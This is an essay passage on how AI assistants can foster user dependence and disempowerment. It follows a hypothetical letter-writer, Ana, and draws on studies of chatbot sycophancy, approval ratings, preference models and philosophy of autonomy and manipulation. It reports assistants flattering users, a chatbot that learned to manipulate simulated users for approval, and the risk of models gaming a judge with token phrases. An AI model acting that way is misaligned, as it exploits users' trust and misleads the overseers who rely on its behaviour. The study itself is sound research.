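But the method is much better at finding dependence that troubles people than dependence they are happy with. The grading instructions list signs such as distress when the assistant is unavailable and statements like "I can't function without you". Ana has never written anything like that, so a grader would have no reason to suspect that she could no longer manage without help. The rate of 1 in 2,500 therefore probably misses many people who are comfortable with their dependence. The rate is also per conversation, so it doesn't measure what share of users are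 dependent.

Asking people directly may not solve this. *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a study of young adults, found that existing measures of AI dependence didn't closely match participants' own views of whether they were dependent.

Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with more severe reliance. Among conversations with that potential, signs of actual disempowerment were also more common when reliance was more severe. This fits the idea that dependence makes people easier to lead astray. However, the same model graded reliance and disempowerment from the same text, and the scales overlap. A user who takes most of her problems to the assistant scores higher on reliance, and often on action distortion too, because she is handing over decisions.

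People generally asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to write, and they accepted the answer with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that users were not passively manipulated, and that they gave up judgement voluntarily while Claude went along with it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, one participant asked a chatbot for relationship advice and then told it, "If we break up and everything goes badly, I'll hold you responsible." That person had handed over the decision and some of the responsibility for it, which a chatbot can't bear.

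### How users rated these conversations

Claude's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher among interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds.

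They then looked for "actualised" disempowerment, where something the user wrote suggested the potential had become real. In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, they found signs of people adopting false beliefs in 0.048% and of people acting against their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then came back to say they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret a message have little reason to return and tell the assistant.

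Among the rated interactions, users gave positive ratings less often than average to those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, but more often than average to those in which they had adopted false beliefs.

The low ratings are partly a product of the method. The grading treated an expression of regret as one of the main signs of a distorted action or value judgement, so it had already picked out unhappy users. The result for value judgements is especially weak, because Sharma and colleagues couldn't find a clear example to test that part of the grading on.

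The result for false beliefs is more informative. Someone who tells Claude that it has opened her eyes has no reason to click thumbs-down, even if she is about to confront her family over a conspiracy that doesn't exist. A rating can reflect a harm only if the person has recognised the harm before giving it. Suppose a man asks for a message to his former girlfriend, rates the draft highly, sends it and regrets it within the hour. If he never goes back to the conversation, the high rating stands, and a developer who trains on ratings will reward the draft.

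Ratings should therefore be least informative about dependence that people endorse. If Ana's values changed along with her habits, she has no regret to report, unlike the man, who could have reported his.

The higher ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential are weaker evidence against trusting user approval than they first appear. A conversation can have this potential without causing harm, and most of these showed no sign that anything had gone wrong. A person who asks for help with a difficult message and gets a good one has good reason to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may reflect a robust human wish to defer. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to decide for themselves. Users choose which conversations to rate, and they probably favour those that went unusually well or badly.

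Timing may also explain part of the gap. The share of positive ratings rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Conversations with that potential therefore came more often from months when ratings were higher overall, but Sharma and colleagues compared them with the average for the whole period. This could exaggerate the gap by up to about 4 percentage points.

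Sharma and colleagues also looked for a preference for disempowerment by checking whether a topic's share of conversations rose in the months when its rate of disempowerment potential was higher. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. Strong correlations are easy to get with only about 14 months of data and steady trends in both quantities. Sharma and colleagues explain that the positive correlations could arise even if users disliked disempowerment in every topic, as long as they minded it less in some topics than in others.

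*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) provides a little informal support. In it, a teacher reports that students early in a course on AI seemed to rate the more sycophantic systems as better.

### Whether the preference model rewards the same thing

Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-up ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a disempowering reply, such as a user asking the assistant to make a decision for them, and kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another Claude model judged which supported disempowerment.

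The test then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. As N increased, disempowering replies would make up a growing share of the selected replies if the preference model favoured them, and a shrinking share if it penalised them. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues ran the same test with one selector that always chose a disempowering reply where it could and another that always avoided them. With the real preference model, the share barely changed, even at N = 32.

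It is somewhat reassuring that the preference model didn't favour such conversations, since raw ratings seemed to. But it did little to discourage them, so training an assistant on its scores would leave the assistant's tendency to take over decisions roughly unchanged. Reinforcement learning can also change a model's behaviour much more than choosing among 32 replies can, so a slight preference that made no visible difference here might still matter in training.

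In one published example, a user with a report due has eaten nothing all day and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice, but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The judge counted only the first as disempowering, and the preference model scored it higher, at 0.838 against −0.139. Many people would agree with the preference model's ranking, since a hungry person who asks for a decision about lunch gives up little control over their life. Sharma and colleagues found other pairs in which only a phrase such as "but you know best" accounted for the difference in the judge's grades, so an assistant trained against this judge might learn to add the phrase without changing the rest of its reply.

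### Changes over time

In the rated interactions, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. This was partly because people rated more conversations about personal matters, but the rate also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matched the release of two new Claude models, though the rise continued over several months. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or users may have sent less feedback about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They examined each conversation on its own, so they also can't tell whether any individual came to rely on Claude more.

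Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, tracked individual users over time. They paid 300 people in the United States and Europe to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them, which yielded 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Over that period, more participants came to treat ChatGPT as a companion. The share of conversations in which participants followed at least one of the model's suggestions about what to do next rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

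This increase could have a cause other than growing deference. Karnam and colleagues found that this steering became more prominent after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and a model that makes more offers will have more of them accepted. Across the whole period, participants followed a suggestion in 18.3% of the model's turns and ignored one in another 24.6%, so they accepted about 43% of its offers. Even if that proportion never changed, more frequent offers and longer conversations could have produced the increase. This would still matter for Ana, because an assistant that ends each reply by offering to write the whole letter gives her many more chances to say yes.

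Accepting an assistant's advice doesn't show that someone has lost control of their decisions, either. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that assessing a person's agency takes more than recording whether they accepted advice, and that researchers should keep changes in use separate from changes in people's lives. Karnam and colleagues measured use, and they recruited only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which left out anyone who had tried ChatGPT and given it up.

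Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat histories of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from chatbots, by their own account or their family's. Unlike ratings, these accounts reflect people's judgement looking back. The histories contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person, and over 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. Moore and colleagues chose these people because they had been harmed, so the study doesn't show how common such cases are. But a company that measured success by how much people used its product would have counted most of the months these people spent chatting as a success.

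### Evidence from other developers

No other developer appears to have published the same comparison of disempowerment and ratings, although Sharma and colleagues released their grading instructions so that others could repeat it. OpenAI's closest figure is an October 2025 estimate, reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time. This estimate and the Claude study can't be used to confirm each other, because OpenAI counted people and the Claude study counted conversations. OpenAI has also combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with user surveys, which can help connect what people do with how they feel about it.

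Independent researchers have more limited data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changes over time, repeated its analysis on WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. After cleaning, that collection had about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million internet addresses, an average of fewer than two per address, and an address isn't always one person. A year like Ana's would be hard to observe in such data.

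Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) sampled a million conversations and found that about 6% of users were asking what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't, so people who objected to an unwelcome answer were more likely to get a flattering one.

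Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations of this kind. In tests that continued real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about relationships roughly half as often as Opus 4.6 had. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because other things also changed between the models. Still, the drop shows that a developer can reduce a behaviour that many users like. Less flattery would do little for Ana, who would rely on her assistant anyway as long as it wrote good letters when she asked.

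The researchers also acknowledge that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. They propose interviewing people some time after they receive its advice.

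## Whether approving of one's own dependence settles the matter

Suppose a researcher does interview Ana. She recently tried to write to her aunt without the assistant and gave up after two evenings, so she now depends on it, and she cheerfully admits this. The researcher explains how developers train such assistants and takes her through the record of her year, and she still approves. Nothing about her dependence has been hidden from her, so if a person's approval can ever settle whether an assistant has served her, it should settle it here.

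### The case for taking her word

Adults are entitled to hand tasks over to others. Most people in cities couldn't grow their own food or set a broken leg, and couldn't learn to within a month. They strictly depend on farmers and doctors, and they are glad to have the time for other things. Few of us think that gladness needs investigating. A critic who accepts people's approval of depending on others for food, but not for writing letters, may only be showing how much he values letter writing.

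Every wish has a cause, including Ana's wish for drafts. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) starts from the observation that nobody's will comes from nowhere. Ana's love of letter-writing may have come from years when phone calls abroad cost too much. If the assistant's part in her present wish disqualifies it, the price of phone calls should also disqualify her love of letter-writing.

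The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have. He argues that many of them are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates these from the bad ones. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), he also challenges Ben Colburn's claim that something is wrong with any preference formed through influences the person doesn't notice. In one disputed case, someone learns what caused her liking for ice cream and goes on liking it. Bruckner argues that Colburn has not shown any defect in such a preference. He adds that he would now require people to reflect on how a preference formed as well as on its content, and Ana has just done both.

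Christman gives the defence its most general form. For any process that a critic says must undermine autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to be formed that way. Ana, for example, might like being led into new habits by an assistant that detects what suits her. Anyone who overruled her would have to apply a standard other than her own, and she could fairly question their authority to do so.

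This is a strong case, but the comparison with farmers and doctors has a weakness, because Ana's standard for judging the drafts shifted while she was using them. A baker's customers can still taste bad bread however long they have been buying it, and a doctor's patients can tell whether they have recovered.

### Where the approval came from

If the same process produced both Ana's dependence and her approval of it, her approval is not independent evidence that the process was good for her. This is the circularity objection. One can state it as a ratio:

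P(she approves | the assistant served her well) / P(she approves | it served her badly)

If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, her approval triples the odds that the assistant served her well. If both are 0.95, the ratio is 1 and her approval does not change the odds.

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines that he is dead set against adopting a child, and that his government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees. He comes to love the child. When he learns what the government did, he is happy about it, because he would not have this child otherwise. He would have been just as happy if a friendly leaflet had persuaded him. His approval comes from his love for the child, so we can't use it to judge whether the method was decent.

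One can build a similar case for assistants from the equations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Let V stand for what a user values and M for the assistant's model of it. At each step the assistant corrects M by a fraction λ of the gap between them, while the user's values move towards M by a fraction α of the gap. Leaving out the other influences in the model, such as friends:

new gap = (1 − λ − α) × old gap

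An assistant that only learns (λ = 0.4, α = 0) and one that only influences its user (λ = 0, α = 0.4) both shrink the gap to 60% of its previous size at each step. In this model, the probability that someone uses the assistant is exp(−γ × gap²), where γ sets how much a mismatch puts people off. The two assistants would therefore produce identical records of use, even though only the second changed its user's preferences.

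*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts an end state of this kind, "preference inversion", in which people experience their dependence as a preference and don't want to recover the abilities they have lost. The prediction is theoretical, and interviews alone couldn't confirm it, because people who were happy just because they had found a good tool would give the same answers.

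But the objection shows only that asking Ana is a poor way to find out whether she is worse off. It also applies to parents, who would have come to love their children in almost any case, yet nobody discounts that love. Ana's defenders can say that her approval is part of what makes her life good, not evidence that it is good, so its source doesn't matter.

I find no easy answer to this as a claim about Ana's life now, but it works less well as a defence of what the assistant did. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, adapts an example from Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah has a virus and wants a baby. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she did not wait, but this is a bad reason for not waiting.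 Similarly, Ana's approval may be an excellent reason to leave her arrangement alone today without doing anything to justify bringing it about.

Another reply is that people want different amounts of autonomy, as they do of other goods, and Ana happens to want less. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) accepts this as long as preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation. But how much autonomy people have also affects which preferences they form, so a person may value autonomy less because they have lost some of it.

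### Wanting to want the drafts

A deeper kind of approval might carry more weight. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of free will distinguishes wanting something from wanting to be moved by that desire. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wishes the craving didn't move him to take it. In a passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that such a man can say he is moved by "a force other than his own". Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is pleased with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Ana is more like the willing addict, because she wants the drafts and likes being someone who wants them.

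On this view Ana's wish is her own, whatever caused it. Frankfurt later wrote that a person, "in making a decision by which he identifies with a desire, constitutes himself". *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies this line to algorithms that filter what people see. If identifying with a desire helps to make the self, there was no complete self beforehand for Ana to be wrong about.

But Frankfurt doesn't think that the willing addict has a free will. The man takes the drug freely, but he would take it even if he came to hate the craving, so he doesn't control whether his conduct follows his wishes. Ana's two failed evenings suggest that she may be in a milder version of his position, and we can't infer from her approval what would happen if she withdrew it.

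Higher-order preferences also change along with the others. Pettigrew points out that someone who becomes a parent usually comes to prefer having a parent's preferences. Similarly, Ana used to like being a person who took trouble over phrasing, and now she likes being a person who doesn't fuss. Pettigrew asks when someone must endorse a preference for it to count as autonomous. If they must endorse it while they have it, a contented addict qualifies, but if they must have endorsed it earlier, hardly anyone who has changed greatly does.

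The assistant may also give Ana few occasions to raise the question. In defining an advanced assistant, Gabriel and colleagues say it should avoid actions that would surprise its user. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) observe in *The Intercepted Self* that an assistant acting within a person's expectations also helps shape that person's behaviour. Each of Ana's drafts can be exactly what she expected because she learned what to expect from the previous forty.

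### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made this the standard example of adaptive preference. The fox unknowingly adjusts his wants to what he can get. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less.

Ana's preference didn't begin as sour grapes, because she could still write her own letters well when she first preferred a draft. Sour grapes could come in later, once she has lost her fluency and begins to say that her old letters were never much good. The month of practice that would reveal lost skill could also test for this. Her preference should survive the month if it rested on experience, and weaken if it came from making the best of things. If it survived, there would be no further objection to it on Elster's account.

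*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* instead argues that the fault is in the reasoning, because some people keep the reason for their preference but change what the reason means. Ana always said that she wrote letters to stay close to her friends, which used to mean telling them things in her own words. She gives the same reason for using the drafts, but now it means that something arrives every month. The paper describes well how a person can drift while feeling consistent. But people also revise what closeness means for good reasons, as when a friend moves abroad, so a change of meaning isn't always a mistake.

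Much of the debate about adaptive preferences concerns deprivation. Martha Nussbaum (2001) wrote about women in India who had lived without clean water and had not thought of it as a wrong. She judges such contentment against a list of central capabilities, the things every person should be able to do or be. She wants to protect these capabilities but leave people free not to use them, so someone with plenty of food may fast. Serene Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, looks for preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for it, and that people would probably revise in better conditions.

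Ana is fine by either standard. She is comfortable, she has friends, and people can flourish without writing well. The result might be different if she had also handed over her money and her medical decisions. But these accounts now rely on a view about what people need, which Ana's ratings can't supply, rather than on her approval or how her preference arose. If it is bad to go without clean water, it is bad however someone came to be content with it.

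### Learning how it happened

Historical accounts of autonomy look at how a person came to have a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman originally proposed. Put in terms of Ana's desire for drafts, they are:

1. She did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
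3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Mele notes that the demand for rationality applies only to past reflection, real or hypothetical. These conditions therefore seem to concern Ana as she was during the change. She paid attention to each step and resisted none of them, but she might well have resisted if she had seen the whole year in advance. The conditions don't specify whether attending to the process means noticing each step or seeing the whole course of the change, and when a change is slow, the result depends on which is meant.

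Christman's later version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, concerns the person's present attitude. She is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how it arose would make her disavow it, meaning that she would feel constrained by it and want to be rid of it. His example is a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she had suppressed. Someone who thinks his upbringing was too strict can still meet the condition if he accepts how he turned out. Ana also meets it, because she has heard how her preference arose and is not bothered.

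Christman anticipates the circularity objection. He excludes any reflection shaped by factors that "guarantee that the self-appraisal in question has a particular result", such as drugs, torture, or an education that allows no questions. In 1991 he had objected similarly to Robert Young's rival account, arguing that severe conditioning could make people identify with a desire even after they learnt its source.

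A year of convenient drafts is hard to put on that list, because Ana can still hear arguments against them and her aunt can still write to complain. But if anyone in Ana's present state of mind would approve, then that state does guarantee approval. An exclusion that broad would also rule out what parents think about parenthood. Christman probably means something narrower, in which case Ana's approval stands.

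He also warns that a person's reflection can be less truthful than their feelings or behavior. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern for his cousin Sue, but breaks into cold sweats at the thought of her leaving. If Ana habitually left her aunt's replies unopened for a week, that might reveal more than her calm answers to the researcher.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

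Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a simpler test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. As Pettigrew paraphrases it, a nudge is legitimate if the person would agree to it afterwards, given all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. He adds that we should ask whether people are glad they were nudged, as well as whether they are glad of their choice, because some would rather make their own mistakes. Ana is glad both that she was nudged and that she chose as she did.

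Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that Sunstein's own test is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, since people might be happy with their choice either way. The same problem arises for Ana, even though her change was modest. She will approve of the assistant's drafts if it takes over, and of writing her own letters if it leaves her alone.

Requiring approval beforehand as well isn't enough, as Pettigrew shows with a numerical example. Before adopting, a man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will value them at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, but he would be exchanging a life he values at 120 for one he will value at 12. An assistant could affect Ana similarly. Suppose she has preferred drafts from the start, but letters of any kind have come to mean very little to her. She would approve before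 and after, and still have lost most of what correspondence used to give her.

The result of the repaired test also depends on how far apart the two questions are. Ana might have said yes every time if the researcher had asked her before and after each new kind of letter, but if the researcher had asked only at the beginning and end of the year, she might at the beginning have said no to the overall change. The test has no rule for deciding which comparison is right.

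### Changes nobody decides on

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have known without it and also changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. People facing such a choice can't simply imagine the result and see whether they like it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul suggests that they choose partly based on whether they want to discover who they will become.

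Ana's case has only part of this structure. She could probably have imagined having her letters drafted, especially if she had ever dictated to a secretary, but it would have been much harder to imagine no longer minding. She was also never in a position to ask whether she wanted to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as changing people in the same gradual way. No single smile, coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance transforms anyone, but decades later both people have changed in ways they could not have pictured. Edna Ullmann-Margalit called it "drifting" when people make such big changes without deciding to.

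Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) directly addresses gradual change. A student may take a music class to come to love music that she can't yet fully appreciate. She only partly understands why it is worth loving, and she judges her efforts by the standards of the listener she is trying to become. Her later approval has some authority over her earlier doubts because it completes a change she was working towards.

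Ana was not working towards anything like that. If she had set out to become a friend who visits instead of writing, and had spent her free evenings travelling to see friends, her contentment with the drafts would be part of her own project. But people change in many harmless ways without aspiring to, as Parfit did when he lost his wish to be a poet. So Callard gives us a reason to trust some later approval, but no particular reason to distrust Ana's.

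### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves at different times and wants every self to have a say. The self making a decision chooses on behalf of them all. Each self assigns a "local utility" to a whole life, and the deciding self takes a weighted average of the local utilities of the selves who would exist in that life. This average is the "global utility" that should guide the decision.

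Ana's monthly scores can serve as local utilities if we read them as each Ana's verdict on years of letters handled in that way. The letter-writing Ana gives −2 to a life of drafts, and the Ana who has got used to them gives it +3. If w is the weight on the letter-writing Ana, and the weights add up to 1:

life of drafts = w × (−2) + (1 − w) × 3 = 3 − 5w

If she always writes her own letters, she never changes, so that life scores 1 whatever the weights. The drafts score higher only if w is below 0.4.

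| Weight on the letter-writing Ana | How she might arrive at it | Life of drafts | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Every year counts equally, with 40 years of writing behind her and 10 of drafts ahead | −1 | Her own letters |
| 0.75 | She favours her present self three to one | −0.75 | Her own letters |
| 0.5 | She gives each Ana an equal share | 0.5 | Her own letters |
| 0.25 | She trusts the later Ana to know better | 1.75 | Drafts |

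Pettigrew counts a nudge as legitimate only if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after the nudge. Afterwards, Ana is likely to give more weight to her new self. If she gives that self three quarters of the weight, the life of drafts scores 1.75 and writing her own letters scores at most 1, whether the earlier or the later Ana judges it, so she approves of the change. Whether the assistant may take over then depends on the earlier Ana, who rejects the change if she gives herself a weight of 0.75 and accepts it if she gives herself 0.25.

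The scale of the scores matters here, as it did under real-time reward. In Pettigrew's example of a contented parent, a three-to-one weighting in favour of the present self still supports adoption, by 38 to 12, because he sets the future parent's attachment as high as 128. If the later Ana's scores were cut to a third, the life of drafts would not come out better, however little weight the earlier Ana was given.

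Pettigrew puts some limits on the weights. Each self should get at least a little, unless its values are morally abhorrent. A self may be owed more if the decision will affect it especially heavily, or if it is a past self whose sacrifices benefit the present one. Ana's earlier self, for example, kept her friendships going for decades, and the drafts now depend on them. That seems a good reason to give her earlier self some weight, but it doesn't determine whether the weight should be 0.3 or 0.5.

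### What an assistant could find out

Even if we could agree on one of these accounts, an assistant would have to apply it from what it can observe.

| Account | What it needs to know | What an assistant could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she wants to have this wish, and whether she could act on a different one | What she says about her wish, and any attempts to stop |
| Elster | Whether she would still prefer drafts if she could write well again | Her choices after a period of practice, if she agrees to one |
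| Nussbaum and Khader | Whether she lacks something that everyone needs | Some of what she can no longer do, but not what people need |
| Christman | Whether the full history would make her disavow the wish | Her reaction to an honest summary |
| Paul and Sunstein | Whether she would judge herself better off under ideal conditions | Her judgement under ordinary ones |
| Callard | Whether she was trying to become like this | Goals she mentioned at the time, and signs of effort |
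| Pettigrew | The strength of each self's preferences, and the weights | Remarks about how far she identifies with her past or future self |

An assistant's developer would also have records of other people. Suppose that nine in ten users who let the assistant write their letters are glad of it a year later. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by Sarah Moss which implies that a new user doesn't know she has a 90% chance of being glad too until she can rule out being an exception. A woman who believes that she owes her friends her own words may well be an exception. And if users would be glad whatever the assistant did, an accurate forecast of their gladness is no reason to let it write their letters.

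The hardest case for Pettigrew's account is a person who has never set any weights, and Ana surely hasn't. He thinks a nudge can still be legitimate if there is strong evidence that she would have set them so as to approve at both times. If there is no fact about how she would have set them, he thinks it wrong for a government to settle the matter by nudging her, even if she endorses the result, because governments should not shape their citizens' ends. He suggests that the same may hold for anyone with very significant power over a person's life. A program that drafts letters seems to have far less power over Ana than a government does, although she can no longer write to her aunt without it.

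## Telling legitimate influence from manipulation

If we can't tell from Ana's own verdict whether the assistant treated her well, we can look at the way it influenced her. Similarly, a judge can set aside a contract because of the pressure one party put on the other, without deciding whether the bargain was a good one.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (Ammann, 2023) takes a similar approach to values. It argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them come about legitimately and others don't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. Ammann concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedure, so a voter who thinks the wrong party won can still accept that the election was fair.

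An assistant could prevent legitimate change by respecting Ana's present values so carefully that she never develops new ones. Ammann describes one way this might happen, "value collapse", in which stating someone's values too explicitly discourages them from exploring those values further. Suppose the assistant turned Ana's wish to stay close to her friends into a target of sending each of them one letter a month. She might come to care about the target and stop wondering whether a friend would rather have a visit.

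### Steering one's own change

Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. One man dozes off at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens closely for weeks until he can hear it. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. A recommender system shows a third person jazz videos, and they become obsessed within weeks.

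Ammann suggests judging such changes by self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and can still slow, stop or redirect it. The man at the concert has a lot of self-determination and the cult member has little. The viewer is somewhere in between, because nobody forced the videos on them, but they never set out to like jazz and the platform had its own commercial reasons for showing them the videos. We can apply this standard without deciding whether loving jazz is good. We can also accept that preferences change and still object to the cult, even if its members are happy.

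Ammann's account doesn't work well for people who choose to give up control. A man who checks into a locked clinic to stop drinking can't halt his treatment for a month, yet most of us would think the clinic was treating him properly. One can answer that he directed the change by checking in, but a fully informed recruit to a cult could say the same about joining. Ammann offers her account as a starting point and accepts that it will rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. She would rather miss those than risk the consequences of abandoning the standard.

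Ana asked for every draft and could have stopped early on, so by this criterion the year began well. But she never directed the year as a whole, and by the end she couldn't easily stop.

Developers have to know why a person's answers changed before they can choose how to train on them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral judgements shift over time, suggests that reweighting a person's answers may suit legitimate changes, while training methods that tolerate noise suit answers that merely fluctuate. If people work out what they think while answering, their later answers are the better guide.

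### What counts as manipulation

Most people would call the cult manipulative, so a definition of manipulation might help to explain what is wrong with it. The philosopher Robert Noggle surveys proposed definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). He imagines that Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of good reasons to offer her. Irving could charm her, nag her or make her feel guilty. He could also manipulate her into depending on his advice by making her doubt her own judgement.

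One common test for manipulation is whether the influence bypasses reason, working without the person's deliberation, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Noggle finds this test either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it misses all of Irving's tactics, because Tonya keeps deliberating throughout. If it covers every non-rational influence, it counts shocking pictures on cigarette packets and dressing well for an interview as manipulation.

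Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. An investigator would ask whether the person knew or could easily have found out how the influence worked, and whether it relied on a weakness. By this test, a nutrition label is fine because it is open and helps people think. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, although Susser and colleagues add that its benefits may justify it.

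Nagging and guilt trips are hard cases for this account, because their targets usually notice them. Susser and colleagues reply that such open attempts are mostly failed manipulation, because people who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account when they decide. This seems too optimistic about nagging, which often works on people who know what is happening.

Noggle's own Mistake Account covers both kinds of case by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt, or giving in against one's better judgement, as a parent does after an hour of nagging. It is hard to decide what counts as a mistake. If Ana no longer cares whether her friends hear from her in her own words, her earlier self would call that a mistake, but she no longer would. Some philosophers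 use the influencer's standard, so a manipulator is someone who offers reasons they themselves think are bad. This standard helps with Irving's case, but less with a program that may have no opinion about its reasons.

Michael Klenk, whose account Noggle also describes, treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness. A manipulator uses a method of influence without regard for whether it reveals reasons for the other person to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. This account suits AI systems better because it doesn't require malice. Training can also look careless in Klenk's sense if developers keep whatever wins approval and never check whether it gives people good reasons. But a reply that survived such training can still contain excellent reasons, so the account may identify a fault in the training method but be of little help in judging a particular conversation.

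Assistants can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't make all their influence legitimate. When Ana opens a blank page, the assistant has to offer a full draft, an outline or nothing, and each option influences how she writes. Nudges have also been defended on the grounds that influence is unavoidable, and Noggle reports a good reply. Passengers on a packed subway train can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate off just as the doors close.

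Other philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as hiddenness and the exploitation of weaknesses, that a case can have to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill thinks agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the accusation of manipulation and asking what is wrong with it.

### Intent in a system that nobody told to manipulate

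Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, separate four features that notions of manipulation draw on:

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people helps the system achieve the objective of its training.
- **Intent:** whether the system behaves as though it were pursuing that influence.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the ways in which the system is trying to change them.
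- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves them worse off.

One proposed definition counts a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The definition doesn't require harm, so a teaching app that secretly conditioned children to enjoy sums could count as manipulative even if it only did them good. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, likewise warns that an influence with a benign aim can still use manipulative means.

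Intent is the hardest of the four to establish. In Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), Klenk gives the example of automated A/B tests, which show different versions of a website to different visitors and adopt the more effective one. The software only compares numbers, so a designer who only wants a good website can end up with one that exploits its visitors, without anyone intending it. Training on approval can have the same result, as with the chatbot that learnt to manipulate simulated users for a thumbs-up.

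For this reason, Carroll, Chan and colleagues define intent by behaviour. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), they propose that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition excludes accidental influence without requiring a human mind. One could look for such intent by changing the circumstances. If flattery stops winning approval from a certain kind of user, and the system stops flattering only those users, it was probably using flattery to win approval. The thumbs-up chatbot did something similar when it encouraged harmful wishes only in the few users who rewarded it for doing so.

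The method is less useful for an influence that works on everyone. If Ana's assistant offers full drafts to all its users because they ask for them, there is no suspicious difference between users to detect.

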